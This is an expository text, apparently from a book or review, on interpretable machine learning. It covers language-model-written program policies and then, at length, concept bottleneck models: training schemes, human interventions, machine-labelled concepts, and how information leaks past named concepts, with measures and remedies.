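The programs beat the standard networks on 15 of the 16 tasks, all except the battle of 8 marines against 9. DreamerV3, a stronger network that learns to predict its surroundings, did better than the programs on both walking tasks but needed much more practice elsewhere. In the maze with the locked door, it took 400,000 steps to reach an 80% success rate, while the programs took about 1,800. Writing the programs cost an average of about $1 to $26 per task, depending on the kind of task.

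The scores in the table may slightly overstate how well the programs perform, because they come from the same practice rounds used to choose which version to keep. Reading the source code was probably not the main advantage, since programs written without it beat the standard networks on the same 15 tasks. The programs Codex wrote from recordings alone were still weak at precise movement, averaging 60 points on simulated walking and running, compared with 81 for the best learning method.

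Readable code is also easier to adapt. A maze program written for a view of 7 by 7 squares failed completely with a view of 5 by 5. A language model then revised the code without running it, and the success rate returned to 100%. But shortening the 8 marines' sight reduced their win rate from 85% to 4%, and the same kind of revision made it slightly worse.

These comparisons are with networks trained for a single task. Comparing programs with a large language model that chooses every move itself may be a fairer way to measure the loss in capability. In *AutoHarness* (2026), programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning on three one-player text games, worse on five and equally well on eight, at almost no cost per game.

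A language model can also write a *world model*, code that computes the result of each action. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model translates a game's rules into Python, and a separate search program uses the code to look ahead. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that this combination beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. People can check such code against the rulebook, but they can't learn from it why the player chose a move, because that depends on a search through many positions.

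A language model asked for a scientific formula may reproduce one from its training text. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that older tests use famous physics equations that probably appear in that text. A newer test, LLM-SRBench, is designed to prevent this. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 111 of the test's 239 problems rearrange a known law to solve for a different variable, and the other 128 include invented terms. Preventing recall matters for teaching because a formula recalled from a textbook adds nothing to what people know.

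### Where readability fails

A balanced tree with 1,000 nodes needs only about nine questions per decision, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies by their total size, some small neural networks scored as more readable than trees, as Lipton's objection would suggest. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes VIPER for producing large trees that let people trace a decision but not predict it themselves.

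The programs from Zhang and colleagues vary greatly in how easy they are to understand. Anyone can understand the StarCraft rule that tells a long-range unit to retreat when an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 just after the unit has fired. But in the corridor battle, the six units make their first move according to the list 5, 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, which sends two west, one south and three east, and no comment in the code explains why. A program for a hopping robot computes the robot's movements from 48,000 stored examples. Its code is readable, but the robot's behaviour depends mostly on the examples.

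A formula can be unclear even when its variables have clear names. For robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write meaningful quantities, such as body posture or forward speed, and then used random search to find the weights that turn these into motor commands. With 20 quantities and six motors, there are 120 weights. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a factory scheduling rule that compares a weighted sum of five measurements with zero. A reader can see which way each measurement pushes the decision, but the researchers left tests with human readers for future work.

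The symbols in a formula or program also need to refer to something. The Pong programs and trees all take a list of objects and their positions as input, not the pixels on the screen. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent systems often get such lists from a neural network. If that network mistakes part of the score display for the ball, a readable rule will send the paddle to the wrong place, and reading the rule will not reveal the error. Rules about photographs of birds have the same problem, since a rule about black wings needs a network to detect whether the wings are black.

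## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to detect concepts such as black wings and keeps the step from concepts to answer separate. An *encoder*, g, turns the input x (the pixels of an X-ray, for instance) into one score for each named concept. A *predictor*, f, turns these scores into the answer:

answer = f(g(x)).

The predictor receives only the scores. It is often just a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed. The encoder is as hard to read as any other deep network, but people can compare its scores with the picture. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one layer so that it has one number per concept, and train each number to match its concept.

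The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers two papers on these models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Much of this work concerns where the concepts come from and how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example consists of an input, the right answer and the right value of every concept. The *concept loss* measures how far the encoder's scores are from the annotators' values, and the *task loss* measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

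- **Independent training** fits the encoder to the concept loss and, separately, fits the predictor to the annotators' values. The predictor does not receive the encoder's scores until the finished model is in use.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores. The predictor can learn to compensate for the encoder's usual errors, but the encoder no longer changes.
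- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising (task loss) + λ × (sum of the concept losses). The task loss now changes the encoder too, so a concept score can drift away from the annotations if this improves the answer. The smaller λ is, the less the drift costs. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network.

For yes-or-no concepts, the independent predictor learns from zeros and ones. Koh and colleagues connect the other two predictors to the encoder's logits, which can take many more values. A score can therefore carry information beyond what the concept's name conveys, which is called leakage.

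### Changing a concept by hand

Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee with this invented formula:

severity = 0.5 + 1.0 × bone spurs + 1.5 × joint narrowing.

For one X-ray, the encoder gives bone spurs a score of 0.2 and joint narrowing a score of 0.9, so the severity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.35 = 2.05. A radiologist notices a bone spur that the encoder missed and sets that score to 1, which raises the severity to 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.35 = 2.85. Changing a concept's score in this way is called an *intervention*. In an ordinary network, a linear probe might find information about bone spurs in the activations, but Koh and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes.

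People can also use interventions to test what the model would predict if a concept had a different value. In the original example, setting joint narrowing to 0 lowers the predicted grade to 0.7, so the high grade depends mostly on the narrowing. These tests show what affects the model's prediction, which may differ from what affects the knee. For example, swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Lowering the swelling score would then lower the predicted grade, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

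How well an intervention works depends on how the model was trained. An encoder might give bone spurs a score of only 0.5 when present and 0 when absent. A sequentially trained predictor compensates by doubling the weight to 2.0, which gives the correct contribution of 1.0. When a radiologist sets the score to 1, the contribution becomes 2.0, twice what it should be. An independently trained predictor has the right weight for the radiologist's value but underestimates severity when nobody intervenes.

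### The first experiments with knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The knee models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing in different parts of the knee. The bird models chose among 200 species through 112 yes-or-no attributes. For the knees, the table gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake. The concept errors for the ordinary network are those of linear probes.

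| Model | Knee severity error | Knee concept error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. For birds, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with joint training and more than 6 points lower with the other two methods.

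A program that always answered "absent" would also have a fairly low error on bird attributes, because most attributes are absent from most birds. The F1 score accounts for this by combining precision (the share of reported attributes that are present) with recall (the share of present attributes that the model reports). Out of a maximum of 1, the bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probes 0.77.

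A bottleneck can also make a model more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the encoder was trained to detect it against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any one of them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to help.

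To test interventions, the researchers simulated a radiologist by copying the annotated values into the model. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in knee severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, although it had been slightly less accurate than the other two before any corrections. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after. More surprisingly, interventions also helped less when the predictor was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small network. This is inconvenient because the weighted sum is the version people can read, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

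The gains for birds are harder to interpret. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so each "correction" came from a profile of the right species, and enough corrections would practically identify the bird. A birdwatcher looking at a blurred photograph could not supply them as reliably.

### Interventions by real users

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interventions help people. In two experiments, 705 participants each classified either ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or ten photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's answer by itself, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could change. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

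| Help received | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The small differences between the three kinds of help could be due to chance, and even the best groups did only slightly better than the model alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, and the improvement over seeing only the answer is then just statistically significant. The people who changed concepts may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for the emails.

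When people intervened, they usually had good reason. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is a matter of judgement, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and intervening did not improve accuracy.

Seeing the concepts did help people catch some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misjudged, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. By contrast, in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people a model's weights made them worse at noticing its errors. Perhaps it is easier to check whether an email asks for a reply than to judge whether a weight is right.

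### Vectors instead of single scores

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything the list omits, and accuracy suffers when the list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore represent each concept with a list of numbers. For every input, the encoder computes two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives the mixture

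p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

Suppose that for "black wings" p is 0.1, c⁺ is (3, 1) and c⁻ is (0, 2). The mixture is (0.3, 1.9). A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black sets p to 1, so the predictor receives (3, 1) instead. To prepare the model for such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced p with the true value at random during training, for a quarter of the concepts on average.

These models detected the named concepts about as well as single-score bottlenecks, and were more accurate on the final task when the concepts left out information it required. In a test on celebrity faces with 256 classes and only six concepts, the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Adding unnamed numbers to an ordinary bottleneck, a form of side channel, also raised accuracy but left interventions with little effect. The embedding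 models responded well to correct interventions and tolerated a few wrong ones.

It is less clear whether users can interpret the vectors. A user sees the probability p, but the predictor uses the vectors, which the encoder computes separately for each photograph. Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" clustered by species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful structure. It also means that the vector can carry information about the species beyond what its name suggests.

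### Who chooses the concepts and who labels them

The concepts in the knee experiment came from a medical study that recorded 18 features of each knee besides the overall grade. Koh and colleagues removed eight of these features, including all those for cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays and the networks could not learn to detect them. Their model therefore cannot report a cyst, even if one is important for a particular patient. For the bird experiment, they started with 312 attributes and kept the 112 that were typical of at least ten species.

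The labels were uneven in quality. Two radiologists graded the severity and the joint narrowing, with a procedure for settling important disagreements, but only one assessed each of the other features. If neither of a patient's knees ever showed definite arthritis, nobody assessed those other features, and the researchers entered zeros. For the birds, a single crowdworker who was not a birdwatcher labelled each photograph. One worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. As a result, a bird photographed from behind may be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible.

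Labelling is also a lot of work. The original bird data contain about 3.7 million yes-or-no values (11,788 photographs times 312 attributes). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that concept labels can cost as much as task labels. Koh and colleagues are more hopeful about medicine, where a doctor already reading an X-ray may need little extra time to note its features, and good concepts may reduce the number of X-rays needed.

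A list of concepts can be wrong for a task even after its labels have been paid for. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that people can rarely identify in advance all the concepts a task will need. For instance, a list without "scales" makes reptiles hard to recognise.

### Concepts proposed and labelled by machines

To avoid these costs, many researchers now have other AI models supply the concepts. The usual procedure has four steps:

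1. A language model lists features that help to distinguish the classes, such as the markings of each species of sparrow.
2. A *vision-language model*, which relates pictures to text, scores every training image for every feature.
3. An encoder learns to reproduce these scores. Some versions skip this step and use the vision-language model itself as the encoder.
4. A predictor learns to compute the answer from the scores.

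The scores in the second step often come from CLIP, a network that turns both images and phrases into vectors. The closer the vector of a photograph is to the vector of "black wings", the higher the score. Another model, Grounding DINO, detects the feature and draws a box around it. A third, LLaVA, generates text answers to questions about an image.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with human ones. They gave every model the same list of concepts, taken from the human-labelled data, so a poor list could not have caused any mismatch. The table gives precision, then recall, each averaged over the concepts.

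| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The results for the shapes are odd, since the concepts are simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures differed too much from the models' training data. They also used fairly small models to limit computation, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better. Not every mismatch is a machine error, given how the bird labels were produced.

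A more lasting problem is that wrong concepts need not make the final answers worse. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same data sets and a fourth one of skin lesions, reports that a bottleneck with CLIP's labels identified bird species almost as well as one with human labels (an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.69). But when comparing a photograph that had a given attribute with one that didn't, the CLIP-based model gave the higher score to the right photograph only about 45% of the time, no better than chance. The model with human labels did so 97% of the time. Someone who checked only the species predictions would have no reason to distrust the explanations.

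Long lists of concepts make this harder to notice. Machine-labelled bottlenecks can have up to ten thousand concepts, and Debole and colleagues suspect that so many scores preserve information about the answer even when the concepts mean nothing. This is to be expected if each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's vector and the answer is a weighted sum of the scores, because the two steps then amount to a single weighted sum of the original numbers. With enough concepts, the predictor can give any answer it could have computed directly from the vector. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses what it calls the linearity problem by putting a non-linear layer between the concepts and the predictor, and proposes a measure of how well a list suits a data set. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead shortens the list by selecting the concepts that best reproduce a black-box model's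 answers, and uses fewer of them for easy inputs.

Lists written by language models are also of limited use for finding machine-only concepts. A language model can suggest a field mark that the researchers had not thought of, but it has to use existing words, so its list would not include the unnamed mixture of feather texture and contrast from the earlier example.

A small number of human labels can correct much of the error that machine labelling introduces. *Concepts Worth Having* combines a vision model's image vectors with human labels for about 340 images, and spreads those labels to images with similar vectors. The table compares the concept F1 scores of the best machine-labelled model and the best combined model in each case.

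| Data | Human labels for all images | Machine labels only | Human labels for about 340 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For the birds, 340 images are 7% of the training set and require about 38,000 yes-or-no labels, compared with more than half a million for the full set. The combined models beat the models trained on the full set of labels on birds and skin lesions, probably because they start from stronger image networks and not because fewer labels are better. Someone who knows the right labels still has to supply them, which for skin lesions means a specialist, but one specialist could label 340 images.

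## How information leaks past the named concepts

A concept score can be right about every image and still contain information that its name does not mention. Suppose a model sorts images into two equally common classes, A and B, through the single concept "striped". Half of the images in each class have stripes, so knowing whether an image is striped doesn't help to classify it. The encoder gives these scores:

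| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Not striped | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Rounding the scores gives 1 for every striped image and 0 for every other image. The rounded scores are perfectly accurate but carry 0 bits of information about the class. The raw scores carry the full 1 bit, because each of the four values occurs in only one class. A small neural network can learn to predict the class from them. A predictor with a single cut-off would get only 75% right, because the classes alternate as the score rises.

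A user who sees a stripe score of 0.91 and the answer A might wrongly conclude that stripes point to class A. If the user corrects the score to 1 because the image obviously has stripes, the predictor receives a value close to the 0.99 of class B and will probably switch to the wrong answer.

Joint training encourages such leaks because they raise the concept loss so little. In base 2, the average concept loss is about 0.075 with these scores, compared with about 0.014 if the encoder always answered 0.99 or 0.01. The task loss can fall from 1 to 0 with this increase of 0.06, so the leak lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above 16. Even then, the encoder could signal the class with 0.98 and 0.99, which would raise the concept loss by about an eighth as much.

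A leak can also involve several concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an encoder that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both animals have fur and tails, but the predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

### Odd and even digits

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the right value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the encoder first, without any information about odd and even. A predictor that used the true concept values could only guess and would be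 right half the time, but with the encoder's scores it was right 69% of the time.

This happens because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A handwritten 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher score, even though both scores are close to zero. The scores therefore preserve part of how the images are arranged, and odd and even digits happen to lie in somewhat different regions. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a simpler predictor in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. The predictor was right 67% of the time with raw scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

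Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random, meaningless ones. Each divided the space of possible images in two with a flat boundary, and an image's value for that concept depended on which side it was on. The task was again to separate odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Correct, using true yes-or-no values | Correct, using the encoder's scores |
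|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

Leakage explains the difference between the columns, but not the rise within the first column, because those figures use the true values. That rise supports Debole and colleagues' suspicion that a long list of concepts can preserve information about the answer even when the concepts mean nothing.

### Definitions and measures

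Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the right answer. *Task leakage* occurs when the representation tells more about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In the striped example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the representation of one concept tells more about another concept than the true value does:

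I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Mahinpei and colleagues found the second form in an artificial task with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the score for one concept should not have helped predict another. But when they compared an example that had another concept with one that lacked it, the score ranked the two correctly about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A list of concepts is *incomplete* when the input reveals something about the answer that the named concepts do not. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero, where the bar means "once C is known". Incompleteness is a property of the list, while leakage is a property of the trained model, but an incomplete list encourages leakage. In the same artificial task, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of the three concepts were present. Someone who knows only two of them can be right at most 75% of the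 time. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts was right more than 90% of the time, because the scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose to measure leakage as the information that the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

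H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, so they estimate it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the answer from the true concept values.
2. Train a second classifier to predict it from the true values and the model's scores together.
3. For each classifier, average the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.
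4. Subtract the second average from the first.

In the striped example, the first classifier can at best give each class a probability of one half, so its average is 1 bit. The second can give the correct class a probability of 1, so its average is 0. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit.

This measure detects leakage that comparing I(Ĉ; Y) with I(C; Y) would miss. Suppose four species differ in whether they have stripes and whether they have long beaks, and the score labelled "striped" tracks beak length instead. The score carries 1 bit about the species, as much as real stripes would, so the difference between I(Ĉ; Y) and I(C; Y) is zero. Makonnen and colleagues' formula gives 1 bit of leakage, because the score adds information about the beak to what the true value of "striped" already provides.

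The estimate depends on how well both classifiers work. If the second is too weak to decode a leak, the estimate misses it. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much information leaked. Their estimates generally fell as they reduced the leak, but a few came out negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information.

A low leakage score can also be misleading when the model's answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, and 0.002 for an "energy-based" model, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's score is low because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore informative only alongside a test of whether changing the concepts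 changes the answer.

### Why the usual training loss does not prevent leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from the losses used to train these models. The concept loss rewards a representation for containing the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. A representation could even encode the whole image and still satisfy this loss, as long as the concept is recoverable from it. The task loss adds to the leakage by rewarding any extra information that helps with the answer.

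Their remedy adds a third loss that pulls the scores of all images with the same concept value towards the same target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is a logit of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. In the striped example, scores of 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 4.6, and the penalty would draw both towards 3. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes any small remaining difference hard to use.

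Almudévar and colleagues tested it by leaving some known features out of the concept list and measuring what share of the uncertainty about those features the representation removed. The table lists this share first, then task accuracy.

| Model | Simple objects | Small photographs, ten classes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0%, 100% | 19.8%, 72.1% | 3.8%, 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1%, 99.9% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
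| Bottleneck with strongest penalty | 0.0%, 24.9% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed the leak completely, and accuracy fell from the ordinary bottleneck's 99.9% to 24.9%. The named concepts were evidently poor predictors of the answer, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy must have come from information outside them. A user who inspected only the concept scores would not have noticed this, because every model detected the concepts perfectly. On the photographs, the penalty hardly reduced the leak but still lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. A weaker penalty on the birds did not lower accuracy (78.3%), but it also removed little of the leak.

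Ordinary bottlenecks even retained information that was useless for the task. In a second set of simple pictures, the answer did not depend on an object's orientation, yet the representation removed about 21% of the uncertainty about that orientation. All three strengths of the penalty reduced this to zero. Removing this kind of leak does not hurt the model's performance on the task, because the leaked information doesn't help with it.

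### The accuracy each remedy gives up

Independent training blocks leakage at the predictor. The encoder's scores may still contain extra information, but a predictor trained only on true labels of zero or one can't have learned what the difference between 0.91 and 0.99 means. Havasi and colleagues compared this with a stricter design that passes only yes-or-no values to the predictor. Their model draws many sets of these values according to the encoder's probabilities, rather than rounding them, and averages the predictor's answers. In an improved version, the encoder predicts the concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn that a bird doesn't have two different beak shapes.

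They tested these models on the bird data with all 112 attributes.

| Model | All attributes right at once | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row is the most alarming, because that model named the right species for 82% of the photographs but got the full list of attributes right for one in a thousand. The last row suggests that a bottleneck can avoid leakage and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. But the comparison favours the yes-or-no models, because their predictor was a small neural network while the others used a weighted sum. Some of their accuracy may therefore come from that network, which is harder to interpret. Training the sequential version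 also took about five times as much computing time as training the ordinary models.

More importantly, the attribute list was complete, because all birds of a species share one profile of attributes. When the list is incomplete, improving the encoder cannot supply the missing attributes.

Lockhart and colleagues point out that rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, which is sometimes useful. They built an artificial data set in which one class consists of examples where nobody could tell whether the concept is present. A bottleneck with rounded scores was right 52% of the time. They then switched off random parts of the encoder, rounded the score, repeated this many times and averaged the results, which indicates how uncertain the encoder is. Accuracy rose to 95%. On the odd-and-even task, the method stayed at 50%, as it should. By the formal definition, the improvement on the artificial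 data is still task leakage, because the true concept carries no information about the class. It seems a more acceptable kind, since a reader will understand a score of 0.5 for "striped" as "the model is uncertain".

Other researchers let some information leak but try to control where. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) build a decision tree from the true yes-or-no concepts, then extend an end point of the tree only if the encoder's raw scores can split the examples there further. The added branches mark the groups for which the concepts were insufficient, and the improvement from each branch is an estimate of the leak. A user can see which predictions depend only on yes-or-no concepts and which also depend on exact scores.

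An explicit side channel gives the extra information its own path. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values for the birds and trained the model with only some of the attribute groups. With the side channel, it was about as accurate as a jointly trained, leaky bottleneck. They could also average out the unnamed values and obtain an answer from the named concepts alone, which lowered accuracy to that of a model without the channel. This supports their view that the channel holds the same information that would otherwise leak. They summarise how much is missing from the list with a completeness score:

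completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

The score is 1 if the named concepts contain all the information in the image about the answer, and 0 if they contain none of it, as with the stripes.

Adding unnamed values does not by itself stop information from leaking through the named ones. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their incomplete bottleneck a spare slot for the missing third concept, the slot did not reliably learn it, and information still leaked through the other two. The training method probably explains why their result differs from that of Havasi and colleagues. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the whole model jointly, so the task loss could still distort the named scores. Havasi and colleagues trained the predictor on the true concept values alongside the unnamed ones, so encoding extra information in the named scores no longer helped.

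### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and lists written by language models do not fix this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. If users insist on accuracy, the missing information has to reach the predictor somehow. Researchers can then realistically choose only between controlling the leakage and building models that nobody will want to use.

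To separate harmless leakage from harmful leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept into two parts. One part, C̄ᵢ, is what a person overwrites in an intervention. The rest, Rᵢ, is a residual that the intervention leaves alone, and R stands for all the residuals together. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything relevant that the named concepts leave out.
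- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all the concepts except the i-th. Once the rest of the representation is known, the part that a person can overwrite adds as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The stripe score of 0.91 fails because it encodes both the stripes and the hidden class signal, so correcting one destroys the other. A model that encoded them in separate numbers would pass.

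Separate numbers are not enough, however, because the predictor might ignore the named concepts and rely on the residuals. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds another loss to the usual two. For every training image, the procedure overwrites all the concept scores with the annotators' values, leaves the residuals as they are, and penalises the model if its answer is wrong:

L_int = average of task loss( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

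Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after a person has corrected every concept. Under certain assumptions, including that interventions change only the intended part, Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but the argument is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. If the right value of "black wings" always arrives in the same place, it is simpler for the predictor to use that value than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere.

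An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga gives this idea surprising support. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its activations with concept values during training. Correcting those activations afterwards improved the network's answers. Even without correction, each activation tracked its concept, ranking a bird with the concept above one without it about 81% of the time.

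The main test used only 22 of the attributes in the bird data, from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage, with a hybrid model that passes 500 unnamed activations to the predictor along with the 22 concept scores.

| | Bottleneck with little leakage | Hybrid with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.61% | 73.31% |
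| Correct ranking of birds with and without an attribute | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The hybrid also responded well to interventions. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the other model with all 22 attributes corrected. To check whether the two models use the concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models' lists had 4.31 inputs in common. Two low-leakage bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, which is not significantly different from 4.31. A hybrid trained without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model.

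These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. Critics who call a leaky model less interpretable also need to explain what they mean. When the list of concepts is incomplete, the low-leakage model's answers are no better explained than the leaky one's. Its description of the bird is just as incomplete, and it gets the species wrong more than half the time.

Correcting a model's concept values can still make it less accurate if the corrections overwrite leaked information. In a test on animals with only 9 of 85 attributes, the added loss made ordinary jointly trained bottlenecks more accurate than independently trained ones, but their accuracy fell as users supplied correct concept values. Those models have no separate residual, so each correction erased information that the predictor needed.

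### What the measurements leave open about understanding

None of the three comparisons (concept accuracy, interventions and top weights) involved people, and each could look good even if users misunderstood the model. Concept accuracy describes the encoder's 22 scores, so it would be the same if the predictor ignored them. Interventions show that the named concepts influence the answer, but not how much other information also influences it.

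The overlap in the largest weights is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that, for one species, five named concepts have a weight of 2 each and 500 unnamed activations have a weight of 0.1 each. The named concepts have the five largest weights, but together they add at most 10 to the species' score. If the unnamed activations average 1, they add 50. The real model may be nothing like this, but a list of the top five weights cannot rule it out, especially since the unnamed activations have no fixed range.

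The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed part of the hybrid matters a great deal. The hybrid was right about at least a quarter of the photographs that the other model got wrong. Both models have the same 22 concepts and detect them about equally well, so most of this gain must come from something other than those concepts. For those photographs, a user who reads the concept scores sees true statements about the bird but not what determined the hybrid's answer.

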